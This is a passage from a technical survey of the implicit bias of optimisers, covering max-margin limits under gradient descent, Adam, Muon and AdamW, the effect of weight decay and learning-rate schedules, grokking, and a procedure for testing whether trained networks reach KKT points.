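Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow by an informal argument and checked it by experiment. The flow closely tracked the weights and the smoothed loss on several architectures, but it was less accurate at large learning rates, and its errors were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. It covers only full-batch training, and an equivalent for mini-batches is an open problem.

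One can check whether a theorem about gradient flow describes the path of a full-batch run by estimating the sharpness at regular intervals and multiplying it by η. Values well below 1 suggest that the flow approximates the path well. If the product stays near 2, the run follows a different path. For values in between, repeating the run with a smaller learning rate and stopping at the same loss shows whether the difference between the run and the flow matters for the prediction.

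Gradient descent can still reach the predicted limit even if its early path does not follow gradient flow. For a linear classifier with inputs no longer than 1, the sharpness of the average logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself. With a learning rate of 100, the stability threshold is 2/100 = 0.02, so the sharpness is below it whenever the loss is below 0.02. Once the loss is that low, the steps are small enough for the part of the theory that covers late training.

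### Logistic regression with large steps

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that the weights in logistic regression converge to the max-margin direction at any constant learning rate. They assume that the weights start at zero and that the data are separable, with support vectors that span all the inputs and each contribute to the max-margin solution. The loss may rise and fall early on, but it eventually falls at least as fast as 1/t. The component of the weights perpendicular to the max-margin direction also converges, and its limit does not depend on the learning rate.

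This result removes the upper bound on the learning rate η from the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, but it needs the extra assumption about the data. It gives little information about the waiting time, because the constants in the proof can grow exponentially with η/γ, where γ is the largest normalised margin.

The same steps can make training diverge with the exponential loss. Wu and colleagues use two inputs, (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), both labelled +1, for which the max-margin direction is (1, 0). Suppose γ is 0.2, the learning rate is 4, the weights start at (0, 1), and the loss is summed over the two examples. With the exponential loss, the second weight goes from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 10,900, while the loss rises from 3.1 to about 2,700 and then above e^(10,000). With the logistic loss, the second weight goes from 1 to −0.85, 0.74 and −0.65, while the first keeps growing.

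Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the logistic and exponential losses to their gradients. Under the logistic loss, the norm of an example's gradient never exceeds that of its input, so overshooting cannot produce ever-larger steps. Under the exponential loss, a misclassified example's gradient grows exponentially with the size of the error. With small steps, both losses lead to the same limit, and many proofs use the exponential loss because it is simpler. Whether such a proof applies to a run with large steps can therefore depend on which loss the run used.

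### Each optimiser has its own margin

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of given Euclidean length. Measuring length with another norm gives a different algorithm, and this family is called steepest descent. The ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry, gives sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest gradient.

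*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe, 2025) extends the theorem of Lyu and Li to this family, for homogeneous networks and infinitely small steps. Late in training, a smoothed margin again never decreases, but it is now normalized by the algorithm's own norm. The limiting directions meet a weakened form of the KKT conditions for that margin, and meet the ordinary conditions if the squared norm is smooth, as it is for the Euclidean norm but not for ℓ1 or ℓ∞. Gronich and Vardi, in their paper on Adam and Muon, later proved that the ordinary conditions hold for every norm.

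Tsilivis and colleagues call the margin of sign gradient descent the ℓ1 margin, after the norm used to measure distances between inputs. The discussion below follows Gronich and Vardi, who call it the ℓ∞ margin, after the norm of the weights.

The choice of norm can change a prediction even for a linear classifier with one training example. For the input (1, 0.5) with label +1, the ratio w₂/w₁ approaches 0.5 under gradient descent, 1 under sign gradient descent and 0 under coordinate descent. On the new input (1, −1.5), sign gradient descent gives a negative score and the other two give positive scores.

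A larger margin in the right norm does not by itself explain better generalisation. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to imitate a sparse network, a task that should suit the ℓ1 norm. Coordinate descent produced more networks that generalised well than gradient descent did. But when they switched from gradient descent to coordinate descent at perfect training accuracy, test accuracy improved only marginally. Much of the advantage must therefore arise before the phase of training that the margin theorem describes.

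### Adam and Muon when the rate decays

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v). Each step changes the weight by −ηm/√v. The parameters β₁ and β₂ set how many recent steps m and v mainly cover, and with the common value β₂ = 0.999, v covers roughly the last thousand. If the gradient barely changes over that period, m is close to the gradient and √v is close to its absolute value, so Adam acts like sign gradient descent.

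Gronich and Vardi (February 2026) prove this for smooth homogeneous networks whose weights converge in direction with a positive margin. The learning rate must decay faster than t^(1/D − 1), but slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity. Under these conditions, Adam's limiting direction is a KKT point for the ℓ∞ margin. Muon replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all 1. Muon's limiting direction is a KKT point for a margin that measures the weights by the largest singular value of any weight matrix. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the other parameters, the margin uses a combination of the two norms, and the ratio of the learning rates determines their relative weight.

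Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks on MNIST with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm, while Adam and a sign-based method with momentum reached the largest ℓ∞ margins. ReLU networks showed the same pattern, although they are not smooth. For these networks, the theorem also requires each example's suitably scaled gradient to converge, and this condition appeared to fail in the experiments.

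A learning rate schedule does not change the path of steepest flow without momentum, but it can change Adam's limit, because Adam's two running averages cover a fixed number of steps, however fast the gradients shrink.

### Three ranges of schedules for Adam

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyses learning rates that decay more slowly, in proportion to t^s with s above −1. It uses a continuous-time version of full-batch Adam with β₁ ≤ β₂ and without ε, the small constant that practical code adds to √v. It assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the normalised margin stays above some positive number.

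| Schedule exponent | Limiting direction is a KKT point for | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| s < 1/D − 1 | The ℓ∞ margin | Smooth network whose weights converge in direction |
| 1/D − 1 ≤ s ≤ 1/D − 1/2 | The ℓ∞ margin | The gradient's direction converges, and no entry of the limit is zero |
| s > 1/D − 1/2 | A weighted Euclidean margin whose weights depend on the run | None |

A rough calculation explains the first boundary. If every weight moves by about one learning rate per step, the weights grow as t^(s+1) and the scores as t^(D(s+1)). The change in scores per step then goes to zero only if D(s+1) < 1, or equivalently s < 1/D − 1. Below this boundary, the gradient hardly changes within Adam's memory, so the comparison with sign gradient descent holds.

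Above the boundary, the loss would fall too fast for v to decay with it. Without new gradients, √v shrinks by a factor of √β₂ per step. If the gradients shrink faster than this, m/√v falls and the weights move more slowly. This feedback limits the loss's decay to about e^(−ct/2), where c = −log β₂, whatever the schedule. With β₂ = 0.999, the loss falls by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps.

The scores now grow in proportion to t, so the weights grow as t^(1/D). This requires m/√v to shrink as t^(−ζ), where ζ = s − (1/D − 1). The second boundary depends on how much new gradients still add to v. With its exponential decay removed, v grows at a relative rate proportional to t^(−2ζ). The total growth is infinite if ζ is at most ½ and finite otherwise. In the finite case, the relative sizes of v for different weights settle at values that still depend on early gradients.

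Adam then acts like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed learning-rate multiplier for each weight. If ω_j is the limit of v for weight j after removing the decay, the limiting directions are KKT points of this problem:

minimise ½ Σⱼ √ω_j θ_j² subject to yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Two runs on the same data can have different values of ω_j and therefore different margin problems. The formula is exact, but finding the values in it requires training the network. In the middle range, it is unknown whether the ℓ∞ result holds without the condition on the gradient. That condition is hard to meet because a weight attached to a pixel that is blank in every image always has zero gradient.

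### What the nonexistence theorems rule out

For s > 1/D − 1/2, Gronich and Vardi also prove that no fixed function of the weights can replace the run-dependent one, at least for some networks. They look for a function R such that, for every separable dataset and every Adam run that meets the assumptions and converges in direction, the limit is a KKT point of minimising R subject to scores of at least 1. R must be locally Lipschitz, which means that its slope is bounded near every point, and must obey a form of the chain rule. A constant R always qualifies but predicts nothing. The two theorems state when it is the only possibility:

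- For linear networks of width one with two inputs and the exponential loss, every such R is constant. The output of these networks is b₁b₂…b_(D−1)(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂).
- For linear networks with a single output, at least two inputs, any depth and any hidden widths, again with the exponential loss, every convex R is constant.

The second theorem rules out every squared norm, and therefore also a margin in any fixed norm. It does not rule out a non-convex R for wider linear networks, but the first theorem implies that such an R must be constant on the width-one networks those networks contain. Neither theorem covers ReLU networks or the logistic loss, but the result about weighted margins covers both.

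The proof uses two training inputs, proportional to (B, 1) and (M, 0), with M much larger than B. Early in training, the second input can produce large gradients whose sizes depend on the starting weights. These gradients fix the relative sizes of v's entries. Late in training, only the first input lies on the margin. Gronich and Vardi can choose the starting weights so that the weights converge to any point in a region of the surface where the first input has a score of 1. The KKT conditions require the gradient of R to be perpendicular to the surface at each of these points, so R cannot change within that region. Varying the dataset extends this result to all weights.

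### A network of degree three

For a three-layer linear or ReLU network without bias terms, D is 3 and the boundaries are at s = −2/3 and s = −1/6.

- With a constant rate, s = 0 lies above both boundaries. The limit is a KKT point for the weighted margin, with weights that depend on the run. If the network is linear and the loss exponential, no fixed convex regulariser exists.
- With a rate proportional to 1/√t, s = −1/2 falls in the middle range. The limit is a KKT point for the ℓ∞ margin if the gradient's direction converges to one with no zero entries.
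- With a rate proportional to 1/t, s = −1 lies just outside the November paper, which requires s > −1. The February paper covers this schedule for every D above 1 and gives the ℓ∞ margin, if the network is smooth and the weights converge in direction.

A training run can satisfy a theorem's conditions and still make little progress toward the limit the theorem predicts. With a learning rate of 0.0003/t at step t, the rates over the first million steps sum to only 0.0043. Adam moves a weight by at most about one learning rate per step, so no weight would move much more than 0.0043 in total. In a layer with 512 inputs and a common initialisation, this is a tenth of the largest starting weight.

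The classification also depends on the depth D. A constant rate is in the middle range for D = 1 and D = 2, and above it for all larger D. A rate proportional to 1/√t is in the middle range for all D ≥ 2.

Gronich and Vardi tested the case D = 3 with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images, using five schedules with s from 0 to −0.7. They set ε to zero, started from very small weights and trained to a loss of 10⁻²⁰. The ℓ∞ margin was largest for s = −0.7, smaller for intermediate values of s, and smallest for s = −0.1 and s = 0. For s ≥ −0.5, the loss fell at the predicted rate. For the constant rate, they took the weights ω_j from the end of one run and used them to measure the margins of all five. That run had the largest margin, as the theory predicts.

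The evidence for the middle range is less clear. At s = −0.3, the ℓ∞ margin rose throughout some runs, but in others it peaked, fell, and did not recover before training ended.

### Runs with ε and an end date

Practical code usually sets ε to about 10⁻⁸. As the gradients vanish, √v falls below ε and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum, which favours the Euclidean margin. The result therefore depends on the order of the limits, as it does for the initialisation scale. Setting ε to zero first gives the three ranges above, but letting time go to infinity first is expected to give the Euclidean margin for every schedule.

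Ordinary runs probably stop before ε dominates the update. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, Adam first increased the ℓ∞ margin and switched to increasing the Euclidean margin only at losses below about 10⁻⁷. Gronich and Vardi compared ε = 0 with ε = 10⁻⁸ under standard initialisation, down to losses of around 10⁻¹⁰. The two settings gave similar margins for most of training. Even at the end, when ε had begun to matter, the ranking of the schedules by ℓ∞ margin had not changed.

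Practical schedules also end after a finite number of steps, so even the results for slowly decaying rates describe limits that no run reaches. Many schedules also have no single exponent. If the rate falls linearly to zero over N steps, then at step t it is falling as fast as a power law with exponent −t/(N − t). For D = 3, this exponent passes −1/6 after one seventh of the run and −2/3 after two fifths. The run therefore passes through all three ranges, and the theorems do not establish which one determines the outcome.

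In such a run, recording m/√v for each weight is more informative. If its absolute value is close to 1 for most weights, Adam is acting like sign gradient descent at that point. If the values are much smaller and the relative sizes of v have stopped changing, this suggests that early gradients still control the steps. Mini-batch noise also lowers the ratio, because it partly cancels in m but not in v, so the test works best with full-batch gradients.

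All three ranges apply only when the loss goes to zero, so they do not describe a language model trained on text. In such a run, new gradients keep replacing old ones in v, so early training cannot fix the relative sizes of v's entries in the way the theorem describes.

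## What weight decay changes

The max-margin theorems assume that nothing limits the size of the weights, but most practical runs use weight decay, which multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step in addition to the usual update. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, because the gradient of that penalty is λw. On separable data, larger weights keep lowering the loss but raise the penalty, so the weights stop growing at a finite size where the two effects balance. Training therefore ends at a weight vector that depends on λ, and its direction is close to the max-margin direction only if λ is small.

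### How small λ must be for a linear classifier

The earlier example with training points (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) shows what "small" means. With the penalty added to the exponential loss, the minimum satisfies

w₁e^(w₁) = 1/(2λ) and ze^z = 1/(200λ), where z = 0.1w₂.

The max-margin direction has w₂/w₁ = 10. The losses in the table leave out the penalty.

| λ | Loss at the minimum | w₂/w₁ | Angle to the max-margin direction | Normalised margin, as a share of the maximum |
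|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 65° | 34% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 | 3.3 | 11° | 96% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 | 3.5° | 99.2% |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 | 1.3° | 99.8% |

These figures resemble those for training without weight decay, with 1/λ in place of the training time. The ratio reaches 9 only at λ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²². At λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, a common value for image classifiers, the minimum has nearly the largest possible margin, but its direction is 11 degrees from the limiting direction, and even endless training would not reduce that angle.

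### The limit of small λ in networks

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends a known result about linear classifiers to all homogeneous networks. Wei and colleagues add a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the logistic loss and assume that the network can separate the training data. As λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimiser approaches the largest margin the architecture can reach.

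The proof compares two networks of the same size. Let N be the norm of the minimiser, γ_λ its normalised margin and γ* the maximum. A max-margin network of norm N has the same penalty, so its loss cannot be lower than the minimiser's. Once both losses are small, the max-margin network's loss is at most about e^(−N^D γ*). The minimiser's loss is at least about e^(−N^D γ_λ)/n, since its worst example alone contributes that much to the average over n examples. Hence

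γ* − γ_λ ≤ (log n)/N^D, approximately.

As λ goes to zero, N goes to infinity and the gap closes.

This conclusion is stronger than Lyu and Li's theorem, which guarantees only a KKT point, but it concerns the global minimiser, which training may not find. In the earlier two-neuron example, one neuron is inactive on both training inputs. Weight decay shrinks its weights without changing their direction, so it stays inactive. If the other neuron's input weights start at a positive multiple of (0, 1), symmetry keeps them on that line. Training then ends with a normalised margin of 1/8 for every small λ, although the architecture can reach 0.26.

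Wei and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks of infinite width, a noisy form of gradient descent finds the global minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The noise roughly amounts to re-initialising a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step, which ordinary training does not do.

They also prove a version for a fixed λ, which guarantees a tenth of the maximum margin. In this version, λ is proportional to (γ*)^(2/D) divided by a power of n(k − 1), where k is the number of classes. The exponent on n(k − 1) must be large enough, but the theorem does not give its value. Even with an exponent of 1, the theorem would require a λ of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ times γ* for a network of degree two trained on 50,000 images in ten classes. Practical values are usually far larger. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ may still have a large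 margin, as the linear example does, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

### AdamW and the bound on each weight

Because Adam rescales each gradient, a penalty in the loss and a direct shrinking of the weights have different effects. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights directly. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if its weights converge, the limit is a KKT point of this problem:

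minimise L(w) subject to |wⱼ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight j.

In other words, the ℓ∞ norm of the weights is at most 1/λ. If L is convex, the limit is the constrained minimum itself.

The reason is easiest to see for sign gradient descent, which Adam resembles when gradients change slowly. With weight decay, each update gives

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight + ηλ × (±1/λ),

where the sign is opposite to that of the gradient. Every step therefore moves the weights part of the way towards a corner of the box in which all weights lie between −1/λ and 1/λ. Weights inside the box stay there, and if they start outside, their distance from it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λΣη), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates so far. At a limit, a weight whose gradient is not zero must sit at the wall towards which the updates push it.

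In the two-point example, both gradients always have the same sign, so AdamW's limit is (1/λ, 1/λ) for every λ. The ratio w₂/w₁ is 1, compared with 3.3 for gradient descent at λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴. On the new input (1, −0.5), AdamW's classifier gives a positive score and gradient descent's gives a negative one.

The theorem requires full batches, β₁ ≤ β₂, and learning rates that never increase and have an infinite sum. It doesn't require separable data or a homogeneous network, so a transformer trained on text is not ruled out on either of those grounds. But the theorem is informative about the bias only if some weights reach the bound of 1/λ. If none do, the KKT conditions require only that the gradient be zero, which is true at any stationary point of the loss.

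Language models are commonly trained with λ = 0.1, which puts the bound, 1/λ, at 10. A layer with 2,500 inputs and a standard initialisation starts with weights of about 0.02, so its weights would have to grow about 500-fold to reach the bound. Mini-batch noise makes this less likely because it reduces Adam's average update. If the noise in a weight's gradient is 100 times as large as the average gradient, the average update is about a hundredth of its full size, and the weight levels off near 0.1 rather than 10. Xie and Li also think weights are unlikely to reach 1/λ when gradient noise is large.

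Their experiments used conditions in which the bound does matter, training a two-layer transformer on a small text dataset with full batches for 12,800 steps at λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight stayed within 1/λ at three settings of β₁ and β₂, while under Adam without weight decay it kept growing. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the largest weight exceeded 1/λ. The theory allows this at a constant learning rate, because ηλ was larger than 1 − β₂. In a typical language-model run with η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, ηλ is 3 × 10⁻⁵, well below 1 − β₂, so noise and limited time are more likely to keep the bound from holding.

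### How long a run must last

Weight decay multiplies what remains of the starting weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Over a whole run, these factors multiply to about e^(−λΣη), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so λΣη measures how much weight decay has shrunk the starting weights' direct contribution. About 90% of that contribution remains when λΣη is 0.1, 14% when it is 2, and 0.7% when it is 5.

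In least squares, this contribution includes the part of the starting weights that the data cannot change. In the earlier example with one training input, (1, 2), training from (1, 1) led to (0.6, 0.2) instead of the minimum-norm solution (0.2, 0.4). The difference, (0.4, −0.2), is perpendicular to the training input, so only weight decay can remove it. With a small λ, the weights reach about (0.25, 0.37) when λΣη = 2.

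The sum is easy to compute for a standard image-classification run with stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

1. The learning rate peaks at 0.1 and falls to zero along a cosine curve, so its average is 0.05.
2. The run lasts 200 epochs of about 390 steps, or 78,000 steps, and the learning rates sum to 3,900.
3. With λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, λΣη is 1.95.
4. Standard code adds the decay term to the gradient before applying momentum. Momentum of 0.9 then counts each gradient about ten times in total, which raises the measure to about 20.

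Without momentum, a seventh of the starting weights' contribution would remain. With it, the remainder is a few parts in a billion.

An illustrative AdamW run for a language model might use λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that. The average rate is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴, so λΣη is 1.65, and 19% of the initial weights' contribution remains. AdamW applies the decay separately from the momentum, so momentum does not add a factor of ten. With 500,000 steps, λΣη would be 8.25.

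Practical runs can therefore be long enough for weight decay to take effect. But the small-λ theorem requires both a small λ and a large λΣη, and for a given schedule the required number of steps grows as 1/λ. In the two-point example, the minimiser comes within 3.5 degrees of the max-margin direction at λ = 10⁻⁶. At that value, the image-classification run would need about 100,000 epochs to keep λΣη the same.

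A moderate value of λΣη can still change the outcome. Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network with large initial weights on 200 synthetic examples, for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. It fitted the training labels within 50 steps. The network stayed in the kernel regime without a penalty, but with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ it left that regime and ended with a larger margin and better test accuracy. Their penalty, λ‖θ‖², shrinks the weights twice as fast as (λ/2)‖θ‖², so the run corresponds to λΣη = 2.

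### Does the initial scale still matter after training?

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much a trained network still depends on its initialisation scale. They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network with skip connections and batch normalisation, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The main experiment combined 25 initialisation scales, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard value, with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs of 300 epochs each. Every run used an initial learning rate of 0.001 with cosine decay, and they took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each. The spread is the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst initialisation scales.

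With plain SGD and batches of 128, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Training for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate barely changed the spread, although this control used only one seed. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the spreads were 4.3, 4.7 and 4.0 points. Weight decay cannot explain these small spreads, since Adam used none and AdamW's λΣη was only about 0.005.

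Das and colleagues then added an ℓ2 penalty to plain SGD. The table gives their results for batches of 128. The λΣη values ignore the cosine decay, as in their paper.

| Learning rate | λ | λΣη | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
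| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

The two runs with λΣη = 0.94 used different learning rates and penalties but had similar spreads, which supports λΣη as the relevant measure. The steep drop between 0.94 and 4.7 is also plausible, because the largest initial weights are 25 times the smallest, and weight decay shrinks weights 25-fold when λΣη = log 25 ≈ 3.2. However, most of these results come from a single seed.

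The standard recipe uses a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and randomly altered copies of the images. After 200 epochs, the spread was zero to one decimal place and test accuracy was 94.2%. Das and colleagues tested this recipe only at the two extreme scales. The recipe also changes several things at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of weight decay. Equal average accuracy is a coarse measure, since two networks with the same accuracy can still disagree on individual images.

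To organise these results, Das and colleagues propose three running totals, which they call clocks:

- (1/b)Ση² for the noise and finite steps of SGD, where b is the batch size;
- λΣη for weight decay;
- Ση for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

The motivating example for the clocks is the two-weight model abx, in which gradient flow preserves a² − b². Weight decay shrinks this difference as e^(−2λt). From the earlier start at a = 2, b = 0, the difference falls from 4 to 0.07 by λt = 2. If λ is small, the run ends near (1.02, 0.98), whereas without weight decay it would end at (2.06, 0.49). Finite SGD steps change the difference only at order η², while Adam changes it at order η.

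The first clock explains why training for 5,000 epochs made so little difference. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, it reached 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16, it reached 4.7, and the spread was 9.7 points instead of 22.8. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise the experiments and do not prove that they hold for networks like ResNet-9. The values at which the spread disappears could well differ for other networks and tasks.

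### Delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training data long before they generalise, a pattern called grokking. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that large initial weights and a small weight decay can produce it. Without weight decay, whether the kernel or the rich limit applies depends on whether the initialisation scale α or the training time goes to infinity first. With weight decay, a single run passes through both regimes, switching at a predictable time.

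The theorem covers gradient flow on smooth homogeneous networks whose initial output is zero. The starting weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large α, and λ shrinks as a power of α. At first the network fits the data with only a tiny change in the direction of its weights, while weight decay reduces their size to about αe^(−λt). As long as this size is large, small changes of direction are enough to fit the data, so the network stays in the kernel regime. The size falls to about 1 when

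t = (log α)/λ.

For any fixed fraction c, the classifier at (1 − c) times this moment approaches the max-margin solution of the kernel regime as α grows. The weights come close to the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem for the whole network at some point before (1 + c) times this moment. The switch takes up a share of the waiting time that shrinks to zero as α grows.

In terms of the earlier measure, the switch comes when λΣη reaches log α, which is about 2.3 for α = 10 and 4.6 for α = 100.

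Lyu and colleagues checked the timing on a regression problem that their theory also covers. The task was to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴. In the kernel regime, the model predicts zero for every unseen entry. The formula predicts the switch at about 230,000 steps. In the experiment, the training loss was minimal after about ten steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. The formula therefore gives roughly the right order of magnitude, even though α is not very large.

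They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 10⁻⁴. It reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps. At a million steps, λΣη was 0.2 and test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten million steps, when λΣη was about 2. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump, as the theory predicts, although the theorem excludes ReLU networks because they are not smooth. Training accuracy eventually collapsed when weight decay was too strong. The network still generalised in the end without weight decay, but gradually.

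The late phase does not always generalise better. For the diagonal linear network, the bias switches from a small ℓ2 norm to a small ℓ1 norm. Lyu and colleagues first trained it on 256 examples with 100,000 input coordinates, only three of which determined the label. Test accuracy was poor in the early phase and later rose to 100%. They then generated labels from a classifier with a large ℓ2 margin, and test accuracy reached 100% early but later fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. Predicting generalisation from such a theorem therefore requires knowing which phase the run has reached and which bias suits the data.

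### Weight decay in language-model training

In a language model, weight decay may matter mainly because it changes how much each step alters the direction of the weights. Many layers feed into a normalisation step that removes most of the effect of their scale. If only the direction of a weight matrix W matters, shrinking W leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the next update larger relative to W. For Adam-type optimisers, the relevant measure of this relative size is the effective learning rate η/‖W‖, where η is the learning rate.

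A rough calculation shows how λ sets this rate. Let u be the length of the optimiser's update before multiplication by η, and suppose that updates are on average at right angles to the weights. Each step then adds η²u² to ‖W‖², while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when ‖W‖ = u√(η/(2λ)), and each step then turns the weights by √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, this angle is about 0.0077 radians, or 0.44 degrees. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing, so each step turns the weights by a smaller and smaller angle.

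Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this explanation. They trained one model with AdamW at λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 0, and continually adjusted the second model's learning rate so that its effective rate matched the first's. The two training losses differed by 0.0048 on average over the whole run, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 produced by changing only the random seed in a representative configuration. When λ was zero and the learning rate kept its original schedule, the losses diverged substantially from each other.

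In 26 further comparisons, on models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues imposed different learning rates and weight norms but kept the ratio between the two the same. Every average difference was below 0.005, but the match depended on the architecture. In one model, removing the normalisation of the attention layer's queries and keys raised the difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Also fixing the learnable scale factors in the other normalisation layers raised it to 0.018. This second change makes the model less sensitive to the scale of its weights, so insensitivity to scale cannot fully explain the match. Liu and colleagues do not settle what the mechanism is.

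Part of the spread in Das and colleagues' SGD results may come from weights changing direction too slowly at large initialisation scales, rather than from a lasting bias set at initialisation. For SGD on a layer followed by normalisation, the effective learning rate is η/‖W‖², so at the start of training it is 625 times lower at the largest scale than at the smallest. For Adam, it is 25 times lower. Consistent with this, SGD with batches of 128 took about 11 epochs to fit the training data at the smallest scale and 79 at the largest.

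The best λ for pretraining also depends on the length of the run. Han and colleagues found that values below 0.1 had little effect on the pretraining loss. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the best value was above 0.1, but with 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3 or 1.0. A longer run accumulates a larger Ση, so it needs a smaller λ to reach the same λΣη. This may partly explain the result, though the experiment does not establish it.

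Weight decay can also be necessary for stability. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studied optimisers that average the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate. Without weight decay, the validation loss of the paper's language models eventually rose in long runs.

None of these uses of weight decay depends on a margin. Liu and colleagues' experiments match only training losses, so two runs with the same effective learning rate may still learn different features. A researcher would have to compare the trained models to find out.

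## How to test whether a trained network shows the predicted bias

The checks so far use a run's settings to judge whether a theorem is likely to describe the trained network. Anyone who has the network, its training data and a few saved checkpoints can also measure the bias directly by tracking the normalised margin and testing how closely the weights align with the direction of a KKT point.

### The procedure

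The score of training example i is qᵢ = yᵢf(θ; xᵢ), and the gradient of that score is gᵢ = yᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ). At a KKT point, the weights θ equal Σνᵢgᵢ, where each multiplier νᵢ is nonnegative and is positive only for examples with the smallest score. Rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network can change the size of the multipliers but not whether they exist, so the test can be run on the trained weights without rescaling them first.

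1. Choose the norm that matches the optimiser.
2. Compute the normalised margin at each checkpoint, starting when training accuracy first reaches 100%.
3. Find the multipliers νᵢ ≥ 0 that minimise ‖θ − Σνᵢgᵢ‖, and report the residual as a share of ‖θ‖.
4. Check that the examples with positive multipliers share the smallest score. One summary is the smallest score divided by the average score, weighted by the multipliers. It equals 1 at a KKT point.
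5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on controls.

Step 3 is a convex problem and needs less memory than the size of the gradients suggests. A network with 4 million weights and 500 training examples has 2 billion gradient entries, but the fit uses only the 500 × 500 inner products gᵢ·gⱼ and the 500 products θ·gᵢ. In a network of degree D, θ·gᵢ equals Dqᵢ.

The choice of norm matters because a network can reach the limit predicted for its own optimiser and still fail a test designed for another. For the single training input (1, 0.5), sign gradient descent ends in the direction (1, 1), and the best fit to the Euclidean condition leaves a residual of 32%. Gronich and Vardi give the condition for a general norm, in which a subgradient of ½‖θ‖² replaces θ. For the ℓ∞ norm, the entry of Σνᵢgᵢ for each weight must be zero if the weight's absolute value is below the maximum. If it equals the maximum, the entry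 must be zero or have the same sign as the weight.

The test needs another adjustment for networks that are only nearly homogeneous. Cai and colleagues define the margin problem using the part of the output that dominates as the weights grow. For a ReLU network with biases in every layer, that part is the same network with all biases removed except those in the first layer.

### Measuring the margin

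Lyu and Li measured the margin of a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST at five points in a run whose learning rate grew as the loss fell. Training accuracy was 100% at all five.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Share of final margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 8% | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 11% | 99.3% |
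| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 39% | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 100% | 99.1% |

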